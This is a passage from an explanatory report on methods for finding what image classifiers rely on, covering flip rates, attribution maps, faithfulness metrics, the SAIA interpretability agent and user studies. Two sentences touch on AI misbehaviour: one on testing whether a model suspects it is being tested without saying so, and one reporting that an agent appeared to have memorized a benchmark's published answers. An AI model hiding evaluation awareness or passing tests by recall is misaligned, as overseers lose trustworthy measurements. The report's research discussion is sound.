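The flip rate aims at understanding more directly because the reader has only one percentage to interpret. The program records whether each photograph's label changed after the edit, then averages the results. Interpreting the percentage still takes some judgement, because grey boxes can cause flips and a second cue can prevent them, but the reader makes that judgement once and can check it with another kind of edit.

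### The price of the shorter route

SPIRE, the method that produced the 63%, uses COCO's outlines to remove people, but most image collections have no outlines. Some features, such as the light or the camera's viewpoint, are also hard to remove from any photograph.

Someone must also suggest the person in the image as something the model might rely on. Testing every pair of objects makes this easy, but only for objects that have been outlined. Methods that need fewer suggestions can give vaguer answers. Plumb and colleagues mention an earlier approach that could show only that a model relied on "something", without identifying it as people.

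The ranking therefore depends on whether the user already has a suspicion. If the user suspects that the classifier relies on people in the photographs, a chosen edit is the most direct test, because it varies the suspected cause, shows the effect on the label itself and summarizes the results over many photographs. TCAV and accuracy by group come next, because they also produce summary figures about people, so the user doesn't have to interpret pictures one at a time. Neither ranks first on directness, because each still leaves the reader to make the inferences listed in the table.

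With attribution maps and searched counterfactuals, the user has to look at individual results, infer what they mean and combine them. A searched counterfactual at least shows that a particular change alters the label. Pages of examples leave the most to infer, because the user must also separate what the detector uses from what the collection happens to contain.

Someone has to suspect that the classifier relies on people before they can test for it with a chosen edit or TCAV. An attribution map, a searched counterfactual or a page of examples can draw someone's attention to a tennis court they hadn't thought of. So can a discovered concept (concept-based) or a cluster of errors (performance-based). This analysis doesn't rank these methods, because what matters is how often people notice the pattern, and only experiments can measure that. Even with a named suspicion, a direct method can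 be inaccurate, because a badly chosen edit measures the wrong thing.

### Reading one kind of output as another

Some inferences are missing because people use a method for a question it doesn't answer. Chen and colleagues call this cross-cluster adaptation, which means applying a method from one cluster of their taxonomy to the objective of another. They consider it common and sometimes useful, but often careless.

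One of their examples is using SHAP values as the coefficients of a linear formula that approximates the model near one input. In the illustrative model, with an empty image as the baseline, a faint racket has a Shapley value of 0.3. If 0.3 were the coefficient of clarity, raising the racket's clarity from 0.3 to 0.6 would add 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 to the score. It actually adds 0.3, because the model's coefficient is 1. The Shapley value measures the racket's contribution to the score relative to the baseline, not how much the score changes per unit of clarity.

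Their other example, which goes in the opposite direction, is a gradient map. It approximates the model in an extremely small region around a photograph, but people usually read it as feature attribution and take the largest gradients to mark the most important pixels. This assumes that the model behaves similarly all the way from the photograph to the baseline. That assumption can fail badly, as it did for the gradient map that seemed to show that the racket detector didn't rely on a player.

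Sometimes an explicit conversion solves the problem. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, needed contributions from LIME, which returns coefficients. They used

contribution of feature *j* = β*ⱼ* · (*xⱼ* − average of *xⱼ*)

where β*ⱼ* is the coefficient that LIME fitted around the input *x*. For the faint racket, with a reference clarity of 0 in place of the average, this gives 1 × 0.3 = 0.3, the same as the Shapley value.

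Other conversions are less reliable. Chen and colleagues point out that replacing the most important features with their baseline values can produce a counterfactual, but the result may be unrealistic or further from the original than necessary. In the photograph with a faint racket, the person ranks as the most important feature. Removing her changes the label but alters 20% of the picture, while erasing the racket would also change the label and alter only 2%.

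The same confusion occurs in medical research. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of clinical trials that interpreted Shapley values close to zero as meaning that an eligibility criterion had no effect on a measure of patients' survival. A value of zero doesn't imply this, because opposite effects can cancel. A positive value also doesn't imply that increasing a feature would raise the score. Bilodeau and colleagues prove this for a simple family of models, *f*(*x*) = *axⁿ* − *x*, with *a* drawn at random from a normal distribution. For a range of baselines, the sign of any complete and linear attribution at *x* = 1 differs from that of the slope for more than a quarter of the models.

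### What would count as understanding?

So far in this report, understanding the detector has meant being able to say what it relies on. Researchers disagree about whether that is the goal, and the alternative goals lead to different tests.

One proposal is that understanding a model means being able to predict it. Selbæk and Hammer automate this idea. From an explanation, they build the predictor

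*g*(*x*) = α₀ + Σⱼ *cⱼ*(*xⱼ*)

where *cⱼ* is the effect that the explanation assigns to each value of feature *j*, and α₀ only shifts the overall level. They then measure how much of the variation in the model's predictions *g* reproduces on new data. On 13 datasets in tables, explanations from SHAP reproduced about 80% of it and explanations from LIME 54%. LIME's figure rose to 76% when they rescaled each feature's effect, so much of its information was present but on the wrong scale.

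Adding up separate effects can't capture every model. One example is the detector that gives 0.6 if either a racket or a person is present and 0 otherwise. If photographs with only a racket, only a person, both or neither are equally common, the best predictor that adds separate effects gives 0.75 for both, 0.45 for one and 0.15 for neither. It reproduces two thirds of the variation in the detector's scores. But with a threshold of 0.5, its label differs from the detector's for every photograph that contains only one of the objects, which is half of all the photographs.

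The choice of test photographs is a more serious problem for this account. Someone who believes that the real racket detector simply detects rackets will predict its answer correctly for about 99.3% of COCO photographs, because the detector is right that often. The belief is wrong for more than half of lone rackets, but these appear in only about three of every 10,000 COCO photographs, so they hardly affect the result. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) also scores explanations by whether they allow an evaluator to predict a model in unseen situations. It separates precision (whether the predictions that follow from an explanation are correct) from generality (how much of the model's behaviour the explanation covers). "It detects rackets" would be general but imprecise for lone rackets, while a sound explanation of one photograph may not help an evaluator predict the model's answer for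 the next.

Zhou and colleagues want understanding to consist of general rules with measured quality. Their main example is a classifier that decides whether film reviews are positive. In one review, SHAP gave the word "memorable" a value of 0.48, and a reader might conclude that words at least as positive as "memorable" generally get 0.48 or more. EXSUM, their framework, turns this into a rule with a condition (which words it applies to) and a predicted range of values. It then measures

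coverage = P(the rule applies to a word)

validity = P(the word's value is in the range | the rule applies)

sharpness = 1 − P(the value of a randomly chosen word is in the range)

The rule about "memorable" covered 1.6% of the words and was valid for only 3.1% of those. Extending the range down to −0.01 raised its validity to 90.4%, but its sharpness fell from 99.8% to 28.6%, because about 71% of all words would have fallen into the wider range anyway.

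Zhou and colleagues also imitated what people usually do by deriving rules from 1, 10 or 30 explained sentences. The rules were about strongly positive words and common words such as "the". Rules based on one sentence varied widely and had low validity. With ten sentences, only one combination of rule and procedure exceeded 80% validity. Rules that started from a prior belief about how the classifier worked also did badly, because the beliefs were mostly wrong. The researchers took about three hours to write their own set of nine rules. This set covered every word and was valid for 89.4% of words in new sentences, but its sharpness was 26.2%, so random values would have satisfied the rules about three quarters of the time.

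This is a useful check on generalizing from a few maps, but the rules describe the explanations directly and the model only indirectly. In the illustrative model, a rule that gives the person a Shapley value of 0.4 would be valid for every Both image, but it wouldn't show how many labels depend on her.

For Jacovi and colleagues, an explanation succeeds when it leaves the listener with a coherent mental model, one that further observations of the AI don't contradict. The test applies to what the listener understood, even if the explainer meant something else. A correct attribution map therefore fails if it leaves the user believing that the detector ignores people. The user can still test that belief on an edited photograph, see the label change, and revise it. Jacovi and colleagues see this exchange as part of explaining. They leave it to society or regulators to decide how long one must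 search for contradictions before accepting an explanation.

Chen and colleagues want to replace "understanding" with narrower goals. They compare explanation methods to a doctor's instruments. An X-ray can reveal a fracture and a heart-rate monitor can reveal an irregular rhythm, but neither provides a general understanding of the patient's health. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) take a similar position in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*. They regard explanations as statistics that summarize very complicated functions, and complain that research papers barely discuss how these statistics relate to the questions people have.

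The flip rate fits this view well because it is a statistic with a sample size, a margin of error and a defined population, the Both images. A user with a specific suspicion needs nothing broader. But a diagnostic covers only what somebody thinks to check, and the user needs some general picture of the detector to think of asking about tennis courts. The mental model that Jacovi and colleagues describe is still useful for that, even if parts of it are wrong at first.

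### Does faithfulness come first?

Many researchers hold that an explanation's other qualities matter only if it is faithful. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that most uses of an explanation require faithfulness, particularly its use as evidence of why a model behaved as it did. If the explanation points to the wrong feature, a developer trying to remove a spurious pattern will fix the wrong thing.

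*Unifying VXAI*, a review of evaluation methods (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026), adds that a viewer can't tell a flawed model from a flawed explanation. If a map of a tennis photograph highlights the player, the detector may rely on her or the map may be wrong. A map that highlights the racket is just as ambiguous but more dangerous, because viewers have no reason to question it.

Requiring faithfulness doesn't settle how to measure it, however. Two common measures apply to a set of features *R* that an explanation singles out as important:

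sufficiency = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* with only *R*)

comprehensiveness = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* without *R*)

where *s* is the model's score. A faithful explanation should have low sufficiency, because the selected features alone should keep the score high. It should have high comprehensiveness, because removing them should lower the score. Shanklin and colleagues prove that the two measures can rank the same explanations in opposite order.

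For example, suppose a detector gives 0.8 to a photograph with a racket, a person and a tennis court. One explanation selects the racket and another selects the person:

| Selected feature | Score with only this | Score without this | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racket | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Person | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The racket ranks higher on sufficiency because it nearly maintains the score by itself, but the person ranks higher on comprehensiveness because removing her lowers the score further. Neither measure is wrong. According to Shanklin and colleagues, calling an explanation "faithful" is incomplete until someone specifies what the explanation should convey, which altered inputs are relevant to that, and how to combine the results. A shop that wants to find rackets in its catalogue needs to know whether a racket is enough by itself, while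 someone who wants to know what happens when the players leave the court needs to remove the players from the image.

The case study by Shanklin and colleagues concerns credit. Lenders in the United States who refuse an application must give the principal reasons, and these must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. Under the official guidance, lenders may find the reasons by comparing the applicant either with people who scored at or slightly above the passing mark or with all applicants. These are different baselines, and changing the baseline was enough to reverse the ranking of racket and person. Shanklin and colleagues examined a procedure by Wells Fargo researchers that selects reasons by their Shapley values. They found that the legal setting justifies some of the procedure's choices but does not settle others.

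Jacovi and colleagues take the opposing view that faithfulness is useful but not necessary. People accept explanations from one another without a guarantee of correctness, and an explanation of a neural network that is both completely faithful and readable is probably unattainable. Zhou and colleagues note that the most correct explanation of a prediction would be a full record of the calculation, which hardly anyone could use. Chen and colleagues treat faithfulness as a first check before expensive tests with people. Passing this check doesn't show that an explanation is useful.

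These replies are convincing against a demand for complete faithfulness, but weaker against the demand that the user's particular conclusion be true of the model. Someone who examines 1,000 COCO photographs will probably see no lone rackets, so the belief that the detector ignores people could remain coherent for a long time. An edited photograph would quickly expose the mistake, and checking the belief against the detector's response to that edit is itself a test of faithfulness. The rest of the explanation can be approximate, as long as someone has tested the conclusion the user intends to act on.

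### Testing the proxy metrics

Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications that introduced automatic metrics for evaluating explanations, or variants of such metrics, and sorted the metrics into 41 groups. Eighteen groups directly address faithfulness, more than address any other property, but there is no generally accepted way to measure it. Few metrics have a threshold for what counts as good. Twenty-five groups apply to feature attribution, but only six have published support for concept-based explanations.

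The metrics themselves need checking, which Selbæk and Hammer did by deliberately damaging explanations. When they shuffled the effects that SHAP had assigned to each feature's values, their own measure fell from 0.80 to −0.42, which is worse than always predicting the model's average output. Infidelity, an established metric that compares the changes an explanation predicts with the changes that occur, failed to detect the shuffling. Two other established metrics, complexity and sparseness, gave damaged explanations better scores than intact ones because they measure only how concentrated the importance is. The datasets were tables, so the results may differ for images, but a metric that rewards concentrated importance would have the same flaw when scoring a map of a racket.

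Stefanowski (2026) likewise warns in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* that good proxy scores don't always mean explanations are correct or useful. He cites experiments in which rule-based explanation methods failed to recover all the relevant features as the number of features grew.

Comparing an explanation with the model's response to a real change avoids some of these problems, but it makes the explanation look unnecessary. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests language models' explanations this way and concedes that anyone who can run the model could find the answer directly. It defends the test as practice for questions with no answer to check against, such as whether a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. The same reasoning applies to the racket detector. If people can be removed from the images, nobody needs a map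 to learn whether the detector relies on them. Comparing maps with the flip rate is worthwhile if the maps will then be used for features that are hard to remove, such as the light or the viewpoint, but a method that works for people may still fail for those features.

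## Can an automated investigator state the pattern and test it?

The methods so far need a person either to suspect the cue beforehand or to recognize it in the output. A language model can do both if it can run experiments on the classifier. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) introduces such a system, SAIA (Self-reflective Automated Interpretability Agent). It returns a sentence describing what a vision model relies on, for example that a vase detector gives higher scores to vases with flowers. It also checks whether the sentence predicts the model's scores on new pictures.

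### The agent's tools

SAIA is an agent, a program in which a language model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses the next one. The user supplies a classifier and a target label. The language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then writes short Python programs that call a fixed set of tools:

| Action | Evidence it supplies |
|---|---|
| Query the classifier with an image | one score, which all the other evidence depends on |
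| Retrieve the 15 highest-scoring photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection | example-based |
| Describe what several images have in common | a guess at the shared feature, which a page of examples leaves to the reader |
| Edit an image and query again | counterfactual, by a chosen edit |
| Generate images with and without an attribute and compare their scores | close to performance-based, but with average scores instead of success rates |

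SAIA receives only scores from the classifier, so it has no attribution maps or concept vectors. It uses words to name the concepts in its hypotheses.

SAIA extends an earlier agent, MAIA, from *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024). MAIA also tests hypotheses by generating and editing images, but it stops once it has reached a conclusion. SAIA adds a test of the conclusion:

1. A separate language model reads the sentence and writes ten descriptions of pictures that should score high and ten of pictures that should score low. All twenty include the target object, but only the first ten include the attribute.
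2. An image generator turns the descriptions into pictures, and the classifier scores them.
3. If the average scores of the two groups differ by more than a margin that the researchers set by experiment, SAIA stops and returns the sentence.
4. Otherwise, the language model receives the pictures and their scores, together with ten high-scoring photographs. It looks for what the high-scoring images share, whichever group they came from, and begins another round of experiments.

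After ten rounds, SAIA stops anyway and returns the sentence that best matched the classifier's behaviour. Most runs end after two to four rounds. A full run of ten costs about $3, and each round takes 10 to 20 minutes.

In one run on a suit detector, SAIA first concluded that the detector relied on corporate settings. But some pictures in corporate settings scored low, and some in other settings scored high. After more experiments, it concluded that the detector relied on the suit being worn by a man, which was the planted pattern.

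### An imagined run on the racket detector

This run is only an illustration, because Li and colleagues did not study tennis rackets. It uses the illustrative model, which adds 0.4 to the score when a person is present, and a required margin of 0.3.

SAIA retrieves the 15 highest-scoring photographs, which all score 1.0 and show players with clearly visible rackets on tennis courts. It then generates images of players on courts, which score 1.0, and of rackets on benches, which score 0.6. It concludes that the detector relies on tennis courts.

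In the test, seven of the ten pictures with courts happen to contain a player, as do four of the ten without courts. The average scores are 0.88 and 0.76, and the difference of 0.12 is too small to support the hypothesis that the detector relies on courts. In the second round, the language model groups the pictures by score. All 11 that scored 1.0 contain a person, and the nine that scored 0.6 don't. Replacing a court with a garden leaves the score at 1.0, while replacing the player with a bench lowers it to 0.6. SAIA now concludes that the detector relies on people. The new averages are 1.0 for pictures with people and 0.6 for those without, so SAIA stops.

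The sentence is correct, but it describes the score rather than the label. All the generated rackets were clear, so the detector would have labelled all twenty pictures "racket". The same is true of the 15 retrieved photographs, where removing the player would change no labels. SAIA could therefore find the pattern without learning anything about the 63% flip rate, which comes from the faint rackets.

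The test also always includes the target object, so it can show that a person raises a detector's score for a racket, but not that a person alone triggers a false detection of a racket.

### The benchmark and its strength parameter

To find out how often the sentences are right, Li and colleagues built 130 detectors with planted reliance of 18 types. The types cover five colours, two materials, six settings, the object's state (such as a kite in flight), and the gender or age group of people in the picture. Each detector combines two existing models. One looks for the object and gives a score *O*(*x*), and the other checks for the planted attribute:

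- If the object is missing, the final score is a random number between 0 and 0.1.
- If the object and the attribute are both present, the final score is *O*(*x*).
- If only the object is present, the final score is (1 − α) · *O*(*x*).

The paper's description of α is confusing. It says the detector discounts the score by "a multiplication factor of α" when the attribute is missing, which most readers would take to mean α · *O*(*x*). But it also says that a higher α means stronger reliance. With α = 0.9, multiplying by α would lower a score of 0.8 only to 0.72. The formula with 1 − α, which comes from a conference poster by Li and colleagues, would lower it to 0.08. That formula also agrees with the paper's measurements, in which the detectors' accuracy falls sharply once α exceeds 0.5. An appendix to the paper labels α = 1 as "no discount", which should presumably be α = 0.

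### How well the sentences predict

The main measure is the predictiveness score, which treats a written explanation as a forecast. A language model uses the sentence to describe ten pictures that should score high and ten that should score low. The program then sorts the measured scores into high and low with a cut-off, and calculates

predictiveness = (pictures whose measured group matches the predicted one) / 20

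Guessing would give about 50% accuracy. In the imagined run, with a cut-off of 0.8, the sentence about courts is correct for 13 of 20 pictures (65%) and the sentence about people is correct for all 20. With a cut-off of 0.5, every picture counts as high and both sentences are correct for 50%.

Li and colleagues compared SAIA with three alternatives. One describes the highest-scoring images without experiments, as the earlier method MILAN does. Another is a MAIA-style agent with the same tools and language model as SAIA. The third runs ten such agents and keeps the most predictive sentence. SAIA's predictiveness rose over successive rounds and exceeded that of all three alternatives, for both strong (α = 0.9) and weaker (α = 0.5) reliance. SAIA approached the score of a correct description written by the researchers.

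Some of this improvement is expected, because SAIA revises its sentence until it passes a very similar test. But the group of ten agents also had ten attempts and kept the best, and it still did worse, so learning from the failed predictions seems to help.

Li and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge which of two sentences was closer in meaning to the correct description. For strong reliance, it preferred SAIA's sentence in 59% to 62% of comparisons, depending on the alternative. This is a modest advantage, since 50% would mean no preference. When both sentences named the right attribute, GPT-4 may have found little difference between them, which would pull the figure towards 50%.

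A language model might also guess the answer without learning much from the experiments. SAIA's instructions mention demographic and contextual biases and give two examples, preferences for white dogs and for surfboards on beaches. Many of the planted patterns are of this kind. About thirty detectors reverse a stereotype, for example by preferring aprons on men. SAIA's sentences were less predictive for these, which Li and colleagues attribute to the language model's prior expectations. The sentences still improved from round to round, so SAIA wasn't only guessing.

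### Two attributes at once

Another ten detectors relied on two attributes each. Five gave a high score only when both attributes were present, as in a wooden bench on a beach. The other five gave a high score when either was present.

| Detectors | Agent | Found both | Found one | Found neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed | SAIA | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Both needed | MAIA-style | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Either suffices | SAIA | 1 | 1 | 3 |
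| Either suffices | MAIA-style | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Li and colleagues suggest that SAIA did badly on the last five because it stopped after finding one attribute. That can explain only one of its four failures, since it found neither attribute in the other three. The racket detector points to a possible more general reason. Either attribute is enough for that detector, so removing one has no effect while the other remains. For the bench detector, SAIA settled on traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings. Such benches are often wooden, so this description is related to the planted pattern but doesn't state it.

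### Teachers, pedestrians and other real cases

Li and colleagues also ran SAIA on two widely used models with no planted patterns, CLIP and YOLOv8. They turned CLIP into a detector by measuring how closely a picture matched a phrase such as "A picture of a scientist". SAIA concluded that CLIP recognizes teachers by signs of authority in a conventional classroom rather than by the act of teaching. They tested YOLOv8, an object detector, on road scenes. SAIA concluded that YOLOv8 relies on side views of people walking at urban crossings to detect pedestrians. Li and colleagues summarize this as a reliance on crosswalks.

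They then looked for real photographs with and without the attributes that SAIA had named:

| Model and target | Generated pictures, with / without | Real photographs, with / without |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| CLIP, wine glass | 0.27 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.20 |
| YOLOv8, biker | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

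The differences all go in the predicted direction, but their sizes change a lot between generated pictures and real photographs. On real photographs, the differences are smaller for CLIP, and almost zero for wine glasses, but larger for YOLOv8. Generated pictures are therefore a poor guide to how strong a pattern is.

The real photographs don't establish the cause either, because nobody edited them. Pedestrians at a crosswalk may be closer to the camera or less hidden by parked cars than other pedestrians, which could account for part of the difference. The pedestrian sentence also combines a pose, a direction of view and a place, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

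Li and colleagues leave it to the models' users to judge whether the patterns are spurious. A crosswalk isn't part of what "pedestrian" means, and a car also needs to detect people elsewhere on the road. A classroom may be a more reasonable cue for "teacher", because without one, a photograph of a teacher may look like a photograph of any other adult.

### Correlations in the generated pictures

SAIA's test depends on the two groups of pictures differing mainly in the attribute it names. But image generators learn from photographs and reproduce their correlations. Li and colleagues found that their generator almost always produced a man when prompted for "a person wearing a tie". Similarly, a generator prompted for a racket in use will probably produce a player on a court, and one prompted for a racket alone may produce a product photograph on a white background. The hypothesis that the classifier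 relies on people and the hypothesis that it relies on outdoor scenes would then predict the scores equally well.

*Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failure* (2026) measured how far such a correlation can mislead. The experiment used simple coloured shapes and two generators, and in the second, changing an object's drawing style also changed its size, by +30% for one style and −21% for another. With the second generator, the F-statistic, which compares the variation between groups with the variation inside them, fell from 11.4 to 3.6 for size and rose from 2.4 to 7.1 for style. Anyone using that generator would have wrongly concluded that style mattered more than size.

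An agent can sometimes work around a bad generator. Li and colleagues replaced half of SAIA's image requests with empty ones, so the generator returned unrelated images. In 80% of these trials, SAIA detected the problem and either disregarded the images or changed its approach, for example by editing a real photograph instead. They also varied the generator's bias towards men from 0% to 100% while SAIA investigated a tie detector that relied on men. SAIA found the pattern every time, but needed more rounds when the generator was biased towards men. This second test covered only one detector, with an easily visible attribute. In the first test, the unrelated images were much easier to spot than a plain background that appears whenever a racket is shown alone.

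### When a sentence is too narrow

A sentence can also pass the test while being too specific. Suppose SAIA concludes that the illustrative model relies on players in white clothing. If the high group shows players in white and the low group shows rackets with nobody in view, the averages are 1.0 and 0.6 and all 20 predictions hold, although the model ignores clothing. If five of the ten low-group pictures instead show players in other colours, those five score 1.0 and only 15 of the 20 predictions hold. The result depends on whether the language model includes such pictures.

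Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, studied this problem for descriptions of neurons, the individual units in a network's layers. In their example, "dog" is too narrow a description of a neuron that responds to all pets, but every picture of a dog activates the neuron, so the description gets a perfect score on a test that only generates dogs. To see which measures penalize such descriptions, they deleted half of the correct labels at random and checked whether each measure's score fell. The difference between two averages, which SAIA uses to decide when to stop, fell noticeably for only 60% of the units they tested. Correlation passed this test and the opposite one, which checks whether a measure penalizes descriptions that are too broad. They conclude that evaluations based on generated pictures tend to favour narrow descriptions and should not be used alone.

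Checking SAIA's sentence on a large set of labelled photographs would help. For the racket detector, "players in white" would fail quickly because COCO contains many players in other colours. "People" would be harder to confirm because few rackets in COCO appear without people.

The benchmark may make the task look easier than it is. Every planted attribute has a short name, because the researchers had to specify it in words or choose an existing age or gender category. The planted penalty also has the same form in every picture. A network that learned its own shortcut might respond to bare forearms only when they are at a certain angle and the racket is blurred, and no short sentence would describe that pattern well.

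### Later investigators

Cost and reliability limited the early agents. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reran MAIA with GPT-4o, which cost $65 to describe 100 neurons in one network and $116 in another. Three open models tried in place of GPT-4o often failed to write working code. *AnyBottle* (2026) includes a shortened version of MAIA's instructions for open models that run locally, and prompts them to conclude after 25 rounds.

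*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) replaced the free choice of experiments with a fixed loop. A small language model proposes a label for a neuron, an image generator draws five pictures of it, and the neuron's average activation becomes the label's score. The language model uses the scores so far to propose another label, ten times in all. On a ResNet18, pictures of the final label activated the neuron more than control pictures did 97% of the time, compared with 90% for the best earlier method. But this measure also uses generated pictures. Another model rated how well images matched the label, and the correlation between those ratings and the neuron's activation averaged only about 0.06.

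Letting a stronger language model choose its own experiments doesn't guarantee better explanations. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.1 tools for studying the components of language models. It averaged 14 tool calls per component, but its explanations matched the published ones about as well as when it read a fixed set of results once. They also found signs that it had memorized the published answer for at least one of the six tasks and could infer others from superficial cues. Their agent studied language models rather than image classifiers, but the same doubt applies to a benchmark in which a tie detector relies on men, because an agent might guess that without running experiments.

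Other recent methods look for unexpected patterns without an agent. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) traces connections between concepts inside a vision transformer and picks out those that the network relies on for a label but that seldom accompany it in a broad mix of photographs. Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, work from real photographs and captions. A captioning model describes every photograph in a collection, a language model extracts the things mentioned, and the program calculates for each thing *e*

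Δ(*e*) = share of the top-ranked photographs with *e* − share of all the photographs with *e*

A biased captioning model changes the size of Δ but not its expected sign, as long as the model mentions *e* more often when *e* is present than when *e* is absent. Fifteen of the associations found in one collection of faces could be checked in another, and 14 of them had the same direction there.

SPELUNKA avoids the generator's correlations but is subject to those in the collection. It reports what accompanies a high score, which may not be what causes it. It would also work poorly for COCO's rackets. Nearly all of them appear with people, so Δ for "person" can be at most one percentage point, well below the five-point minimum that Parent and colleagues generally use for reporting an association.

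## Which kinds of explanation have helped people find such patterns?

To test whether an explanation helps, researchers need a model whose pattern they know and participants who don't know it. They usually plant the pattern in the training data and check that the model has learned it. Then they compare what people conclude from an explanation with what others conclude from the predictions alone. No kind of explanation has worked best in every experiment. Attribution maps have helped little, especially when participants weren't told what to look for, and few explanations have helped more than a plain grid of pictures sorted by score.

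### Maps for quality testers

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, made training pictures by pasting birds onto skies and dogs onto a bamboo forest. A network trained on these pictures could tell skies from forests with 97% accuracy when no animal was in view, so it had learned to use the background. They made maps with 15 attribution methods and compared each map with an ideal one, based on the map of the same background without an animal. The similarity was between 0.78 and 0.98, where 1 means identical. These scores depend a good deal on the choice of ideal. One method, VarGrad, scored 0.98 on this comparison but 0.075 against a plain mask of the background.

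The researchers also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells classifiers of animals. The testers saw photographs of dogs, the model's predictions and one of three kinds of map: gradients, integrated gradients, or SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over many noisy copies of a picture. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The median ratings were:

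| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Most testers of the model that relied on the background said its maps highlighted something they hadn't expected, but some of them recommended it anyway. They rejected the model with wrong labels more firmly, mainly because its predictions were wrong, which they could see without a map. No group saw predictions without maps, so the experiment can't show how much the maps contributed.

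### Tags, stripes and blur

The 2020 study showed that maps can reveal a classifier's reliance on the background to someone who already suspects it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues studied what happens when people have no such suspicion. They added concept-based and example-based explanations, and a control group.

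They used X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees, and photographs of dogs. They added a small hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background to the training images of one class. To check that a model had learned this signal, they added it to images the model had put in other classes and counted how many the model then moved to the class with the signal. This is a flip rate measured by adding a cue instead of removing one. They called a model spurious if the rate was above 85%, and normal if it was below 10% for every signal and class.

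Three measures compare explanations from the two models. If *S* is the similarity of two explanations, they are

known-signal detection = *S*(spurious model on images with the signal, ideal explanation)

cause for concern = *S*(spurious model on ordinary images, normal model on ordinary images)

false alarm = *S*(normal model on images with the signal, spurious model on images with the signal)

Known-signal detection should be high, because the ideal explanation gives all the importance to the signal. Cause for concern covers the case where a user doesn't know about the tag and looks only at ordinary X-rays. It should be low, because if both models produce the same maps for those X-rays, the user gets no warning. The false alarm measure should also be low. When it is high, a model that ignores the tag gets much the same map as a model that depends on it.

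For maps, the researchers treat a similarity of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and anything above 0.75 as high. Results for the hand X-rays included:

| Measure | Gradient, tag | Gradient, blur | Guided backpropagation, tag | Guided backpropagation, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.13 |
| Cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.51 |

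Both methods found the tag and missed the blur, even though the test for a known signal tells the method's user exactly where to look. A tag is a small object with a clear edge, while blur is a quality of the whole background. (An appendix also lists similarities of 0.49 to 0.92 for the blur model under a measure it doesn't define, which are hard to reconcile with these figures.)

The false alarms are more worrying. On the dog photographs, the normal model's gradient maps resembled the ideal map for the tag slightly more than the spurious model's did (0.76 against 0.71). Someone who saw the tag highlighted would therefore learn almost nothing about whether the model used it.

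The cause-for-concern figures are harder to interpret. The researchers conclude that maps don't reveal an unknown signal, but a similarity of 0.37 is weak on their own scale, so the two models' gradient maps did differ. Judging whether 0.37 is unusual would also require the similarity between two normal models from separate training runs. The conclusion is still plausible, because a user normally has one model and no clean version to compare it with, and a map can be different without looking wrong.

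TCAV gave fewer false alarms than the maps. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested those concepts by name, but it missed the blur even then. When they tested only the concepts a radiologist would use, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the scores for the spurious and normal models were statistically indistinguishable. Discovering concepts automatically with ACE did not solve the problem of finding signals unknown in advance. Its segmentation step isolated the tag in only a quarter of the images tested and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

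When a model relied on the signal, influence functions ranked more training images containing it near the top, but only if the test image contained it too. A user who doesn't know about the signal has no reason to pick such a test image. Models that relied on the signal also scored better than those that didn't on a common proxy metric, the share of top-ranked training images that belong to the test image's class.

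Finally, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated classifiers of dog breeds on the same five-point scale. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious signals and left the other uninformed. The medians were:

| Shown to participants | Normal model, not warned | Normal model, warned | Spurious model, not warned | Spurious model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
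| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The researchers conclude that only participants who were warned and given TCAV scores rejected the spurious model. Without a warning, no explanation led people to reject it conclusively.

A rating of 3 can mean that someone didn't notice the pattern, or that they noticed it and didn't mind. In pilot studies for *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) found that people judged a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. They therefore asked participants directly which attributes the model used.

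### Peekies and Stretchies

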